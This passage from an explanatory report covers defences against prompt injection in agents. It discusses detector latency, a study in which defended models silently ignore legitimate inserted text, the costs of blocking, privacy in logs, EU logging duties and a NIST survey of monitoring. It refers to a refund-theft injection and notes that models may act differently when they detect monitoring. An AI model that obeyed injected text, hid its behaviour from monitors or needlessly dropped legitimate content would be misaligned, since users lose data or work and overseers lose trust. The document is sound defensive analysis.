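Writing out a reason for each verdict also takes time. The small language model in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* writes about 36 words of reasoning before its verdict. A single request took a median of 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software, compared with the paper's target of 100. When the model processed 32 requests together, the average fell to 37 milliseconds per request. That average applies to delayed review, where requests can wait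 for a batch to fill, but not to inline checks, where a customer is waiting for the result.

An application can hide some of the delay by letting the model read a ticket while the detector checks it, and holding only the resulting tool call until the check finishes. If the model takes three seconds to write the call and the check takes two, the customer waits no longer than without the check. The model may already have followed the injection when the check finishes, but the application hasn't yet run the call.

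### Damage to legitimate text

A defence can also do harm without raising an alarm. If a translation system ignores every sentence that looks like an instruction, an attacker can't control it, but its translations of manuals and contracts will be missing sentences.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that reveals such omissions. In one task, the model has to list every university in a document, and the researchers insert a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to its list. A model that ignores the question leaves Stanford out, and an ordinary security test would give it full marks.

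The researchers call the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the inserted text its security, and the share in which it doesn't ignore the text its fidelity. They ran 1,168 such cases on 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. None did well on both measures:

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
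| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |

Defences that perform similarly in a security test can differ greatly in how much legitimate text they cause a model to ignore. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the operator's instruction over an injected one. DefensiveTokens, a different defence, gave Llama 3.1 8B similar security, but the model ignored legitimate inserted text in 53.7% of cases, compared with 26.1% under SecAlign and 7.7% with no defence.

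The loss also occurred in agents. In 252 tasks with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed the inserted text, but in 27% to 47% of cases they ignored it, although the task required them to process it.

These numbers don't transfer directly to monitors, because Hermon and colleagues tested models and defences built into them. The inserted questions, some of which used typical attack phrases, were also more conspicuous than most instructions in real documents. The fidelity figures may be too high, because they don't count a refusal to do the task as ignoring the text. Still, a filter that silently removes a suspicious paragraph from a ticket causes the same kind of loss. If the application shows that it has withheld a paragraph, the support worker can at least open the original.

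Some of the loss seems avoidable. The researchers trained a SecAlign model further, rewarding it for processing inserted text instead of ignoring it. On editing tasks held out of training, the share of inserted text it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed less than 1% of the insertions.

Where a text remains ambiguous, the right decision depends on what each mistake costs. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of letting an attack through and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of dropping legitimate text. Dropping the passage is cheaper on average if

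$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}.$$

In the example with ten attacks a day, about 0.9% of alarms are real. Suppose wrongly dropping a ticket costs £5. If a successful attack costs £500, the threshold for blocking is 1%, and the company should let flagged tickets through. If an attack costs £5,000, the threshold is 0.1%, and the company should block them, even though more than 99% of the blocked tickets are harmless. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't show that blocking is a mistake. The formula only compares blocking a ticket with letting it through, however, and sending it to a person or switching off the web-request tool may be cheaper than either.

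### Private text in the logs

Someone investigating an alarm needs to see what the agent read and did. For a helpdesk, that includes names, addresses, complaints and sometimes payment details. After the refund theft, the log of tool calls would contain the same customer record that the attacker stole. A central log collects this data from every request, so it can be a more valuable target than any single ticket.

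The report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues lists this conflict among the barriers. A paper they cite notes that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. If a client's contract forbids the helpdesk to retain the client's messages, the helpdesk can still check them inline but won't have them for a later investigation.

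OpenTelemetry's conventions leave input and output messages out of traces by default. According to the conventions, recording messages directly in the trace best suits settings such as testing before launch, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules are either met or don't apply. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, they recommend storing the messages separately. Retrieved documents are also recorded only if the operator opts in, and even then the trace may contain only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the current index of these fields, warns that input and output messages are likely to contain users' personal data.

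Products differ in whether they record prompts and responses by default. NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content* explains that traces from its guardrail software record token counts, model names and the guardrails' decisions, but include prompts and responses only if the operator turns that on. AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, records inputs and outputs by default once a developer connects it to a tracing service, so a company could be storing its customers' messages without having decided to.

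### What an investigator could reconstruct

The company can reduce the private text it keeps in several ways, each of which removes some evidence. For the refund theft, the choices compare as follows:

| What the company keeps | What an investigator could reconstruct | What someone who stole the logs would get |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The instruction, the stolen record and the outside address | The private text of every request |
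| Redacted text | Probably the instruction and the order of the calls, perhaps not the customer or the address | Whatever the redaction software missed |
| Hashes | Whether a ticket exactly matches another text that someone still has | Little, unless the original text is easy to guess |
| Full text for seven days | Everything in the first week, then nothing | At most a week of private text |
| Detector scores and tool names | That a web request followed a record search, and how suspicious the ticket seemed | Patterns of use, but no text |

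Redaction software replaces items such as names and card numbers. It can replace each item with the same substitute every time, so an investigator can tell that two requests concerned the same customer without learning who it was. But a message can be private without containing a name. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations which found that detectors of personal data mostly missed sensitive material such as sexually explicit stories. Redaction can also remove evidence of an attack, for instance if the software treats the attacker's web address as personal data.

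Hashes work well if the original text survives somewhere else. The helpdesk's ticket system probably still has the ticket, so an investigator could confirm that the agent read that exact version and find every other request that included it. If even a comma had changed, the hashes wouldn't match. Hashing is also weak protection for phone numbers and other short entries, because a thief can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

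Detector scores alone are poor evidence. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.97 whether the alarm was correct, and an attack that the detector missed has a low score, just like a harmless ticket. The company also can't run a better detector later on text it has deleted. Scores don't guarantee anonymity either, since the times and details of someone's activity may be enough to identify them, according to another source cited by Rao and colleagues.

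A combination may be the best compromise. The company could keep scores, tool names and keyed hashes for a year, encrypted full text for a week, and the full text of flagged requests until someone has reviewed them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would delete about 99% of the text after seven days. It would also delete the text of attacks its detector missed, unless someone discovered them within the week. A false note in an agent's memory can easily cause harm after that, so the ticket named in the note's source label should remain available in its own system.

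### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Both the provider of such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't generally require them to store every prompt in full, so how much text they can delete is partly a matter of legal judgement.

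High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the recruiter in David C's example of the hidden line in a CV would probably have this duty, but an ordinary refund helpdesk probably wouldn't. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

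### NIST's survey, and who can see what

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 800-4, a broad survey by Rao and colleagues of problems with monitoring AI systems after launch. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report gives total workshop attendance as over 250, but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

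The report's security category barely covers prompt injection. The only barrier it lists as specific to security is deceptive behaviour, such as a model acting differently when it detects monitoring. The report discusses incident and vulnerability reporting separately, as problems for all six categories. It does not measure detectors or costs, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how large each difficulty is. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before most of the detector studies discussed here.

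Several of the practitioners' complaints apply to inspection. Participants said that monitoring was expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and that qualified staff were hard to hire. One concluded that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must accept paying more. Under operations, the report describes logs scattered across many machines and services. For the helpdesk, the ticket, the tool call and the network connection might be recorded in three systems, and an investigator would need a shared request number to link them.

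Participants also complained that other parties often held the information they needed. For the helpdesk, the provider has the model's internal states, while only the company knows which addresses it has approved and which tool calls ran. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor.

Sharing complete logs would fill many of these gaps, but it would also expose customers' text to more people. A provider could instead run a detector on the model's internal states during each request and return only a score. The helpdesk could consider that score alongside the tool call it had on hold, and the provider wouldn't need to retain the ticket. For the refund theft, a high score and an unlisted address would together be good grounds for refusing the call. To find out later why the score was high, the operator would still need its own copy of the ticket.
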